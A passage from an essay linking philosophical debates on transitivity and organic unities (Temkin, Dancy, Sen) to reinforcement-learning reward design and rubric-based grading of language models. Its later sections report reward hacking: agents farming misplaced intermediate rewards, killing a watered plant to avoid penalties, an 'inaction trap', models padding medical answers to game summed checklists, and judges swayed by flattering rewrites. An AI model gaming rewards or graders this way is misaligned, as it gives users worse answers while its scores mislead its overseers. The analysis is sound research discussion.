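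Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough to get from torture to mosquito bites, just as seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one. If the duration doubled at each step, the sequence would run from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites. But he doesn't describe the pains in between, so we can't check whether each pain would still seem better than the longer, milder one that follows it.

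Temkin also uses spectrum arguments about many people alive at the same time, which avoid the problem of long lives. One such argument starts with curing a single person of a terminal illness and ends with curing a vast number of headaches. Voorhoeve reports that in the one relevant study he knows of, only a minority of respondents accepted the combination of judgements that produces the cycle. This is a good reason to doubt at least one of the judgements, but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show which one is wrong.

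### Nebel's argument for transitivity

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) argues that the spectrum verdicts can't all be true. His argument uses lives that combine good and bad experiences, and relies on the principle that anything better than a good outcome must itself be good.

For example, suppose we add the same pleasures to every life in the torture spectrum. They are enough to make the last life, with mosquito bites, good overall, but not enough to make the first life, with torture, good. According to the step-by-step verdicts, each life is better than the next. The second-to-last life must therefore be good, because it is better than the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier life, including the one with torture. But that life isn't good. Someone who keeps all the verdicts must therefore say that at some point in the series a good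 life is worse than one that isn't good.

Many people would find this harder to accept than intransitivity. A defender of the Essentially Comparative View might reply that whether a life is good also depends on what we compare it with. Nebel argues that views that make value relative to a reference point conflict with intuitive judgements. His argument doesn't show which step of the spectrum to reject. But the principle it relies on is hard to give up, because we often use the fact that something is good to decide whether it is worth choosing.

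Other philosophers defend transitivity by appealing to the meaning of "better". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) observe that someone seems to contradict himself if he says the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but denies that the soup is better than the dessert. Temkin allows that people can use "better" so that it is transitive by definition. But he thinks we also use it to mean that, all things considered, we have most reason to rank one outcome above another. Whether those rankings are transitive depends on our reasons, not on how we define "better".

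### An outcome's history is not an alternative

In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy (2005) argues that Temkin confuses the claim that an outcome's value can depend on how it came about and who is in it with the claim that its value can depend on what the alternatives are. Only the second claim conflicts with the Internal Aspects View, because an outcome's history is part of the outcome. For example, whether it is good that someone has a house may depend on whether she bought or stole it, and we can take this into account without considering any other option.

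If the inequality in A+ is harmless because it arose from adding new people, A+'s score can include that fact too. The score would then stay the same whether we compared A+ with A or with B. Dancy points out that this preserves transitivity but doesn't by itself resolve the paradox, because we would still have to revise one of the three verdicts.

He also answers Temkin's argument that cycles can arise when a principle applies to some comparisons but not others. In Dancy's example, A scores a total of 9 on five principles, B scores 6 and C scores 2. A sixth principle, which applies only when we compare A with C, gives A −2 and C 10. So A beats B by 9 to 6, and B beats C by 6 to 2, but C beats A by 12 to 7.

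Dancy replies that we can use the sixth principle in every comparison if we give B a score of 0 on it. C then has 12, A has 7 and B has 6, so there is no cycle. He compares this to a principle that judges married people partly by how faithful they are. An unmarried person gains and loses nothing under that principle, but a married person's infidelity can still count against him when we compare the two.

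This works when each outcome has its own score on the sixth principle. Under the Narrow Person-Affecting View, outcomes don't have such scores, because whether Quinn's 5 counts against X depends on whether Y is available. Dancy would instead interpret concern for people as concern for how much their lives get better or worse within each outcome. This avoids the cycle, but it leaves out the complaint that Quinn could have had 10, which was the reason for preferring Y.

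Dancy accepts that alternatives can sometimes affect value. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter, a desert in Arabia, by camel. He wrote that going by camel would have been a stunt if he could have gone by car. The ride would have been just as hard and dangerous, but having an easier alternative would have changed its meaning.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen calls this dependence on the available options "menu dependence". In his best-known example, a dinner guest can take the last apple from a basket or have nothing. She has nothing because she doesn't want to be greedy. If the basket had contained two apples, she would have taken one.

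Her choices break a standard rule of consistency. If an apple is the best choice from a larger set of options, it should still be the best from any smaller set that contains it. She chooses the apple when the options are that apple, another apple and nothing, but refuses it when the only options are that apple and nothing. The apple is the same in both cases, and few people would call her irrational.

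We can remove the inconsistency by describing her options more fully. "Having an apple" covers both taking one of two apples and taking the last one. She ranks taking one of two apples first, having nothing second, and taking the last apple third. This ranking is transitive, and it explains both choices.

Voorhoeve applies the same repair to a view about whom to help. Suppose we can save one young person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. On this view, we should save the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000. But if we can save the one person from death, the slight impairments become irrelevant. We should then save the one rather than the billions. If all three options are available, we should save the 10,000.

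The choices between pairs form a cycle if we describe the options only as helping "one", "10,000" or "billions". Voorhoeve treats helping the billions when their claims are relevant as a different option from helping them when their claims are irrelevant. The ranking from best to worst is then the billions with relevant claims, the 10,000, the one, and the billions with irrelevant claims. This ranking has no cycle, although the first and last options can never be available together.

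He adds that the view needs this repair only if it is a claim about which outcomes are better. Someone might instead save the one person because ignoring him would be disrespectful, even though saving the billions would have a better outcome. Her choices would then form a cycle, although her ranking of outcomes would not.

Horta defends the Internal Aspects View in a similar way. On one principle he describes, people who actually exist have priority over people who might have existed. A+ may then be better than A if A+ is actual, but not if A is. We can include which outcome is actual in the description of each outcome or treat it as a separate fact. Either way, he argues, the reversal doesn't show that "better than" is intransitive, because we are comparing different things each time.

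### When a finer description explains nothing

Temkin objects that this repair loses much of what makes transitivity useful. A buyer choosing among seven cars can compare two, discard the worse one and compare the better one with the next, finding the best in six comparisons. This works only if each car stays the same option throughout. Voorhoeve replies that we can still compare options in pairs once we describe them with the full set in mind, and that transitivity matters mainly because it prevents us from judging every option worse than some other option.

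Dancy has a related objection. Suppose we have ranked "A when the alternative is B" above "B when the alternative is A". If C becomes available, neither description fits, and we can't use the ranking to compare A and B. He concludes that such a ranking only records past evaluations. That is true if we describe the options just by listing their alternatives. But the guest can use her ranking to make new choices, because she knows why the second apple matters. If someone adds a pear to the basket and leaves only one apple, she can work out that taking the apple would still leave fruit for others.

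A more serious problem is that describing options finely enough can remove any cycle. Suppose someone ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. She can replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and do the same for B and C. She then has six options, each appearing in only one comparison, so they can't form a cycle. If we may include every difference in the description, any preferences count as consistent. A diner who prefers an apple to an orange, but switches to the orange when he hears that pears are also available, would be as consistent as Sen's guest.

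We therefore need a reason to treat two descriptions as different options. Voorhoeve, following Broome, counts only differences that the view we are testing treats as grounds for choice. This excludes the pears if the diner says they don't matter to him, but not if he insists they do. In that case, consistency can't settle the dispute, and we have to ask whether it is reasonable to care about the difference.

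It helps to check whether the same difference matters in other choices. Taking the last biscuit or the last seat can be greedy for the same reason as taking the last apple. If the pears affect only this diner's choice between this apple and this orange, then by mentioning them he has described his change of mind without explaining it.

### What to do with a cycle

An evaluator who finds a cycle should first recheck how she described the outcomes. In the mere addition paradox, she should check that the people in A also exist in A+ and B, and that their well-being in A+ already reflects any effect of living alongside worse-off people. If one comparison assumes a fact that another leaves out, correcting the descriptions may remove the cycle. She should add a fact about the alternatives to a description only if she can say why it matters.

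If all three populations are available, she should then rank them together and decide whether the availability of B changes her view of A+. If she thinks the worse-off people in A+ have a complaint because they could have had 80, she has a reason to rank A+ last, even if she thought it as good as A when those were the only options. If B is not possible, she should leave it out of the ranking, since nobody could have given those people 80.

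If the cycle remains, she has to choose between revising a verdict and giving up on assigning each outcome a single score. For the torture spectrum, she has good reason to revise a verdict, because Voorhoeve's evidence makes the verdicts suspect and none of them depends on a third option. She might keep the verdict about the first and last lives and look for the step where she gave too little weight to the fall in intensity. If no step stands out as wrong, she may have to admit that one of them is mistaken without knowing which.

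She may trust every verdict about X, Y and Z because each is based on the same reason, that someone could have been better off. She can then keep a separate ranking for each set of options. The scores she uses in one set may not apply in another, as the shortfalls in the earlier table show.

Handfield suggests another possibility, that some outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Someone who accepts this can give up a single score and keep transitivity. In the mere addition paradox, it isn't enough to say this about A and A+. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity still makes A better than A+, so they would also have to withdraw the claim that A is better than B.

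Without a single score, she can't safely eliminate options two at a time, because the order of the comparisons can decide the winner. If she starts with X and Y, she discards X, then discards Y in favour of Z. If she starts with Y and Z, she discards Y, then discards Z in favour of X.

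## Writing a reward for an AI agent

Someone training an AI agent usually has to turn her values into numbers beforehand, whereas an evaluator who ranks outcomes herself can change her mind when she notices an interaction. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Designers often discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay.

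According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), this model's key assumption is that the reward is "Markovian", meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A designer who accepts this assumption values each state without considering what came before it, much as in Moore's isolation test, and then adds up the results. The computer scientists who study the assumption don't make this comparison with Moore, since their claims are about rewards and behaviour, not intrinsic value.

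### Exactly one of two rooms

Suppose an agent should visit exactly one of two rooms, A and B.

| Rooms visited | Intended value | Reward of 1 for each room | Reward that depends on earlier visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If each room has its own fixed reward, both rewards must be 1, so visiting both rooms earns 2. The interaction term is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0, or −2. Smaller rewards don't help, because both must still be positive if visiting either room alone is to be better than visiting neither, and the agent then does best by visiting both.

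The designer can fix this by making the state record which rooms the agent has already visited. The agent then earns 1 for the first room it enters and loses 1 if it later enters the other. "In room B" and "in room B, having visited A" are now different states, so she has widened the unit of value, as Tucker did with the happy friendship. The agent receives the same reward whether she explains the −1 in Moore's way, as 1 for the room and −2 for the combination, or in a variabilist's way, as the value of a room that is bad to visit second.

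These totals assume no discounting. If later rewards shrink by a tenth per step and the second visit comes one step after the first, visiting both rooms is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is more than visiting neither.

Recording visited rooms in the state also makes the agent's problem larger. With two rooms and a corridor, the number of states grows from three to eight, and the agent needs data about each. With ten rooms, a full record can take 1,024 forms, but this task needs only 12: no rooms visited, only one of the ten visited, or more than one visited. The designer should therefore record only the history that affects value.

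### Tasks that no reward on current states can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that the problem is general. They imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward to get a learner, Bob, to carry out a task. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They prove that, for some tasks of each kind, no Markov reward works.

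One of their examples closely resembles the two rooms. It has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts a policy only if it takes a different action in each state. Two policies do this, and in each state one takes the first action and the other takes the second. If a reward makes both policies optimal, both actions must therefore be optimal in each state. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so taking the same action in both states would also be optimal, which Alice wanted to rule out.

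In another example, Bob should always move in the same direction across a grid, but any direction is acceptable. If the state is just his position, no reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others. Adding his previous direction to the state would let Alice reward him for repeating it.

In another example, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. No reward can distinguish the two policies, but this is less worrying because someone watching Bob couldn't distinguish them either.

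By the theorem, some tasks cannot be expressed with a reward in some environments. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this as the claim that every finite environment has such a task. That is too strong, since in an environment with only one state a reward can single out any set of actions.

Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is in small environments by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real designers don't choose tasks at random, so this doesn't show how often they will have trouble. A designer who can fully describe her environment can check her own task with an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which finds a suitable reward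 or determines that none exists. She has to know which environment the agent will be in, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

### When a sum of rewards is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and ask when a sum of rewards can represent them. They begin with the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

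- Completeness: we can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity, which Debreu's theorem also requires.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. They give each history *h* a utility *u*(*h*), and the reward for a new event *t* can be the resulting change, *u*(*h* then *t*) − *u*(*h*). The changes always add up to the utility of the complete history. In the two-room case, entering the second room changes the utility from 1 to 0, so its reward is −1. Because this works for any utilities, we learn very little about value from it. Brown similarly argued that additivity hardly constrains anyone who may choose the parts freely. Such a reward can also require the agent to remember everything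 that has happened.

For a reward that depends only on the latest event, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". In terms of utility, it requires that for any event *t* and any two futures A and B,

*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)],

where γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1. An event may therefore reduce the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when *u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), where *r*(*t*) is the reward for *t* alone.

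The two-room task violates the fifth axiom. Visiting room B is better than doing nothing by 1 if the agent has not visited room A, but worse by 1 if it has. If *t* is the visit to A, γ(*t*) would therefore have to be −1. Bowling and colleagues show that Abel's example with two states and two actions violates the same axiom.

The axiom resembles separability in one direction of time, since a shared past can't reverse the ranking of two futures. Velleman's judgement about the politicians conflicts with it, because he thinks the earlier part of a life can determine which ending is better. Debreu's theorem derives a sum from full separability, whereas the derivation here relies partly on preferences between gambles.

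The "reward hypothesis" in the paper's title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of every goal as maximising an expected sum of rewards. The theorem settles only which preferences fit this hypothesis, though *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats it as having settled the hypothesis itself. If a designer's preferences depend on history, she can often make them fit by adding history to the state, but she then has to decide what the state should include.

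A designer could also use several rewards at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), this can pick out any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that don't choose at random. For the two rooms, she might use one reward to require at least one visit and another to require at most one. But if these requirements apply to the expected number of visits, an agent can meet both by tossing a coin to decide whether to visit both rooms or neither. It then makes one visit on average, but both possible results are worth 0.

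*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity instead. The result is a ranked list of rewards, in which the second matters only when the first is tied. This suits a designer who thinks no gain in speed could justify any extra risk of disaster. The approach doesn't help with the two rooms, because it still assumes that past events don't affect preferences about the future.

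### Making the record cheaper

Much recent work on history-dependent reward treats these limits as known and focuses on how an agent can keep track of history efficiently. A common tool is the reward machine, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes as a finite-state automaton that summarises the history relevant to the reward. For the two rooms, the machine has four states ("neither", "A", "B" and "both") and attaches rewards to the moves between them. If the agent can observe the machine's state as well as its own position, the reward again depends only on the present.

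The simplest way to use such a machine is to treat every combination of position and machine state as a new state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) points out that this wastes data, because the agent has to relearn how a corridor works each time the machine changes state, even though the corridor is the same. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns about the environment and the machine separately.

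Suppose there are 225 positions, 4 actions and 10 machine states, and the agent needs 100 observations to learn what an action does in a given position. Learning this separately for each machine state requires 225 × 4 × 10 × 100, or 900,000 observations. Learning it once for all machine states requires 90,000. If the machine is deterministic, the agent needs only one more observation for each of the 2,250 pairs of position and machine state, which brings the total to 92,250. In tests on five maps with seven reward machines each, QR-Max was 10 to 100 times more efficient with data than the methods Trapasso and colleagues compared it with. But the agent must be able to observe the machine's state, and someone has to specify the machine.

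This saving is possible only because history affects the reward but not what happens next. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) contrasts reward machines with models in which the environment's behaviour also depends on history, as it would if a door locked after the agent's second visit. This resembles the difference between context that changes what a thing causes and context that changes its value directly. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows both the reward and the environment's behaviour to depend on history. Each reward can depend on everything the agent has observed and done, so a step can't always be valued in isolation, but the agent still maximises the sum of the rewards.

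Some other objectives also don't add up rewards. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that makes *k* attempts and keeps only the best score, so a mediocre attempt has value only if none of the others succeeded. It proves that policies that use the history can do better by a constant factor than policies that use only the current state and the attempt number. It also shows that a short summary of the history is enough. Intuitively, an agent on its last attempt needs the score it has to beat, but not the steps that led to that score.

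Researchers also use history-dependent rewards to train agents built on language models. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes penalizing an agent for any observation it has already had in the same episode. If every failed action produces the same error message, the agent is penalized for every failure after the first, even if it tried different actions. A repeated observation is worth less, like the second identical painting in Chisholm's example. But the penalty is meant to help the agent learn, and doesn't imply that repetition is bad in itself.

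### A pickle before the ice cream

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock describes an agent who wants vanilla ice cream. A friend offers to provide it if the agent eats a dill pickle first. The plan would achieve the goal, but ice cream is much less enjoyable after a pickle. Pollock concludes that a plan's value isn't a function of the values its goals have in isolation. He adds that an agent has to evaluate all its plans together, because adopting one can change the value of another.

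He proposes that an agent store values for simple states, add them by default, and store a separate value for a combination only when addition gives the wrong answer. He doesn't think agents should evaluate every complete state of the world, because even if only 300 yes-or-no facts mattered, there would be about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

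Suppose ice cream alone is worth 10, a pickle alone is worth −1, and eating the pickle and then the ice cream is worth 3 in total. Adding the separate values would give 9, so the agent stores 3 for the combination and uses that instead. The ice cream then adds 3 − (−1) = 4 to a plan that already includes the pickle. Pollock defines a state's value in a context by this subtraction, so it is the same as contributory value.

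This requires very few stored values if most states don't interact. By Pollock's estimate, 150 simple states that matter would require about 300 stored values, compared with 2³⁰⁰ entries in a full preference ranking. But the advantage disappears when interactions are widespread. If an agent should visit exactly one of ten rooms, his default rule gives the wrong value for every combination of two or more, so all 1,023 non-empty combinations need an entry. Pollock also allows an entry to be a formula, so a single rule about the number of rooms visited would solve the problem, as the short record did.

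Pollock's example supports his claim about plans, but not Moore's claim about organic unities. The pickle spoils the taste, so the person enjoys the ice cream less. If we value the enjoyment and not the ice cream, we can record less enjoyment and still add up the values. Pollock says that in such cases one state interferes with the causal process by which another produces value. He also says that he is studying how agents evaluate things, not the metaphysics of value. The example gives a designer a reason to reward the enjoyment, if she can measure it, instead of the serving of ice cream.

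### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A designer who can't measure what she cares about may reward steps towards it, which risks treating a means as good in itself, the error Moore warned about. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, shows how harmful this can be. In its example, an agent has to pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 unit of reward, to reach a goal worth a large amount. It then spends a long time in a neutral state before it can try again.

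Suppose the goal is worth 20, the intermediate state is worth −1, and each round takes 50 steps. The agent earns 19 per round, or 0.38 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it is on the way to the goal. The agent can then collect 1 per step by waiting there, but only 21/50, or 0.42, per step by completing rounds. It therefore waits, and its true result is −1 per step, the worst possible.

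Designers can make the same mistake when they learn the reward from people's choices. They commonly show people two short clips of behavior, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward whose sum over each clip predicts the answers. People tend to prefer a clip that ends closer to the goal, so the fitted reward may assign value to closeness itself. Van Roy describes an agent that was trained this way to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and stopped at the top of a ladder leading to a key it needed. He and a colleague have proposed scoring each clip by its summed reward plus the expected value of what comes next, so that the expected future can explain the preference without a high reward for reaching the ladder.

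Van Roy also points out that people may judge a clip using a different state from the agent's. Someone who remembers that a robot has already visited room A may dislike its visit to room B, but a model whose only input is the current room can't represent that reason.

A designer can reward progress without changing which policy is best. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for each improvement on the previous day's time. If she has no penalty for slower days, she can collect rewards forever by alternating between fast and slow runs. She has to subtract as much for getting slower as she adds for getting faster, so that returning to an earlier time earns nothing overall.

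### Penalising side effects against a baseline

Plans also have side effects. A designer can't list every vase an agent shouldn't break, so some researchers subtract a general penalty from the reward for changing the environment. They have to choose a baseline to compare the current state with. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes three: the starting state, the state the environment would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state that would result if the agent did nothing at the current step ("stepwise inaction").

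Suppose a robot spills coffee at the first of ten steps, and the stain remains. At step five, someone else opens a window and leaves it open. The penalty is 1 for each difference from the baseline at each step.

| Baseline | Penalty for the stain | Penalty for the window | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 6 | Penalises changes the agent didn't cause |
| Inaction throughout | 10 | 0 | Penalises one action repeatedly |
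| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 0 | Ignores harm already under way |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to close the window, even if the person who opened it wanted fresh air. Using inaction as the baseline avoids this because the window would have opened anyway, but it counts the spill ten times. It can also give the robot a reason to undo good work. If the robot earns a single reward for watering a dying plant, it is then penalized at every step that the plant is alive, and it could stop the penalty by killing the plant.

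*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly and never penalises doing nothing. But this also gives the robot no reason to clean up the stain. If the robot leaves a tap running, it is penalised only when it opens the tap. By the time the floor floods, doing nothing would lead to a flood too, so the flood adds no penalty. To prevent this, the designer has to base the penalty for each action on how its later consequences differ from those of not acting.

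In the terms Dancy used against Temkin, the starting state is part of the outcome's history, whereas the inaction baseline is an alternative that never happened. A single inaction baseline doesn't produce cycles, because every option gets one score, measured against the same alternative. The stepwise baseline changes as the agent acts, so two routes to the same final state can receive different penalties. Researchers on side effects present these baselines as ways to control behaviour, and don't claim that value itself depends on what would otherwise have happened.

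The designer must also decide how to measure the difference from the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two approaches. Relative reachability penalises actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach other states, so it penalises breaking a vase more than moving it. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The paper generalises the second approach by allowing other ways of scoring actions and by adjusting the weight of the penalty during use instead of fixing it beforehand.

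A designer can't use any of these baselines to tell whether a change is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well an agent has performed. Saving a building from a fire may be as large a change as burning one down, so too heavy a penalty on impact will stop the agent from doing either.

*RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment on a related risk. It penalises particular actions an agent takes on the way to a result, rather than distance from a baseline. When the researchers trained agents on the penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run because the agents learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. The paper calls this the "inaction trap". It recommends keeping the reward for the result as the main signal, penalising the agent only for what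 it does, not for what it fails to do, and giving credit when it does what a rule requires.

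## Grading AI outputs singly, by checklist or in pairs

A simple formula can reward a robot for entering the right room, but none can measure the quality of an AI's medical answer, so a person or a model has to grade it. The grader is often a language model, and researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use the grades to compare models and to reward them in training.

A grader can read one answer and score it, for example from 1 to 10. Like the isolation test, this assumes she can tell how good the answer is without seeing alternatives. She can instead use a checklist, also called a rubric, score the answer on each item separately and add up the points, which assumes additivity. Or she can read two answers and choose the better one. Her verdict on an answer may then depend on the comparison set, because an answer that looks thorough next to a short one may look rambling next to one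 that is better organised.

HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations, uses checklists. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), physicians write the criteria for each conversation and assign each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model then checks the answer against each criterion separately. The points add up to a score for the conversation, which can be negative, and the final result is the average over all conversations. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that developers also sum or average by default when they turn checklists into training rewards.

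### The right dose of the wrong drug

Suppose a checklist gives 4 points for a correct dose and 3 for clarity, and takes away 2 for naming the wrong drug. One answer clearly recommends 500 mg, the correct dose of the drug the patient needs, but names a different drug that is harmful at 500 mg. It scores 4 + 3 − 2, or 5 out of 7. Another answer clearly names the right drug and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist about the dose. It scores 3, so the dangerous answer ranks above the safe one.

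A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If naming the wrong drug lost 8 points, the dangerous answer would score −1 and rank below the safe one. But an answer that named the wrong drug and gave no dose would score −5, even though the patient would be less able to act on it. Whatever the penalty, adding the harmful dose gains 4 points. No fixed set of points can capture this interaction, because the dose improves the answer if the drug is right and makes it worse if the drug is wrong.

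A veto sets the total score to zero if the drug is wrong. A conditional criterion gives points for the dose only if the drug is right.

| Answer, clearly written | Sum | With a veto | With a conditional criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, correct dose | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Right drug, no dose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong drug, no dose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong drug, harmful dose | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Both repairs put the safe answer above the dangerous one, but neither separates the last two rows. To separate them, the grader needs another conditional item, such as one that deducts 6 points for giving a dose of the wrong drug. Instead of adding up points, she could also read the whole answer with the checklist beside her and choose one score. An overall judgement can put all four answers in the right order without a rule for each combination, but it is harder to check than a sum.

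*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto of this kind, setting the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. A veto is easy to state, but it gives a slightly flawed answer that fails the same score as a terrible one, and a single mistake by the judge can reduce a good answer's score to zero.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use conditional criteria that allow for the judge's mistakes. They first record which criteria depend on which others. If *p* is the judge's estimate that the answer meets a criterion, and *q* is the estimate that it meets the prerequisite, the criterion earns this share of its points:

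*p* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)*λ*).

Here *λ* is the share of a criterion's credit that is kept if its prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 where the criterion wouldn't apply. Suppose the judge is certain the dose is correct but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance the drug is right. With a strong prerequisite, the dose gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 per cent of its 4 points.

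They trained the same small language model with three versions of the reward. On 500 HealthBench conversations, the model scored 56.7 with a plain sum, 54.6 with strict conditions that removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, and 62.9 with the graded conditions. The three versions ranked in the same order on a writing benchmark and a legal one, and with a second model. Strict conditions did worse than the plain sum, which ignores the dependence. This suggests that a rule can describe value correctly and still be a poor training reward if the judge applying it is unreliable. However, HealthBench's standard score is also a sum, so a higher score doesn't show that the model improved in cases where the sum is misleading.

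### Training on sums and on overall judgements

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared adding up scores for checklist items with giving one overall rating. They used a language model to write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They then trained a model on each subject, with another language model judging its answers. In one version, the judge checked each item and a formula added up the weighted results. In another, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating gave the strongest results, though Gunjal and colleagues note that a sum is easier to interpret and leave the choice to developers.

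The checklist still helped. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on overall ratings scored 35.9 per cent when the judge had a checklist and 23.9 per cent when it didn't. A judge may therefore do best to consider each part before judging the whole.

Gunjal and colleagues also required that a grader be able to assess each item by itself. This makes a checklist easier to apply, but it can cause the same problem as with the wrong drug. One of their medical questions concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. An answer that recommended all 780 at once, more than five times the reference dose, could earn 5 points for the formula and 3 for using the patient's details, and lose 1 for not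 mentioning the risk, for a total of 7 out of 22.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more revealing experiment, because it tested the trained models on criteria not used in their training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions, with three runs for each kind of reward. "Coverage" is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed checklists, which resemble those used in training. "Appropriateness" is its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

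| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if the answer meets all of it | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model learned to write answers four times as long, which earned many easy points but made the main advice hard to find. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria. The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation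 lowered it by only 0.9.

The criteria were identical word for word, so the gains in the last two rows must come from how the researchers combined them. Grouping the criteria recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using an overall score recovers nearly two-fifths. No criterion penalised burying the advice, and that omission may explain some of the remaining loss. The experiment therefore doesn't support attributing the whole loss to interactions between criteria that an additive checklist misses.

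The result also varies by subject. In science, neither regrouping the original criteria nor scoring them as a whole recovered more than 3.2 points of appropriateness. In writing, training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. Language models, not clinicians, did all the grading. The result is still good evidence against training on a plain sum for medical advice.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

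The way a judge uses the scale can also distort a checklist's result. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that two criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects. If a judge usually gives 0.9 for a correct dose and 0.1 for an incorrect one, but 0.6 for clear writing and 0.4 for unclear writing, the dose counts four times as much as the writing. Asking which of two answers is better avoids having to set a scale, but it introduces other errors.

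In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily style distracts a language model acting as judge. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and recorded which answer each of four models preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35 per cent of the verdicts when the judge compared the answers side by side, but only 9 per cent when it scored each answer separately.

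In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, so they were equally good by the standard the judge had to apply. Judges scoring the answers separately gave them the same score 85 to 93 per cent of the time, while judges comparing them declared a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time. Tripathi and colleagues found that separate scoring still reliably put answers that followed the instructions above answers that broke them, so the many ties and few reversals did not come from judges giving everything the same score.

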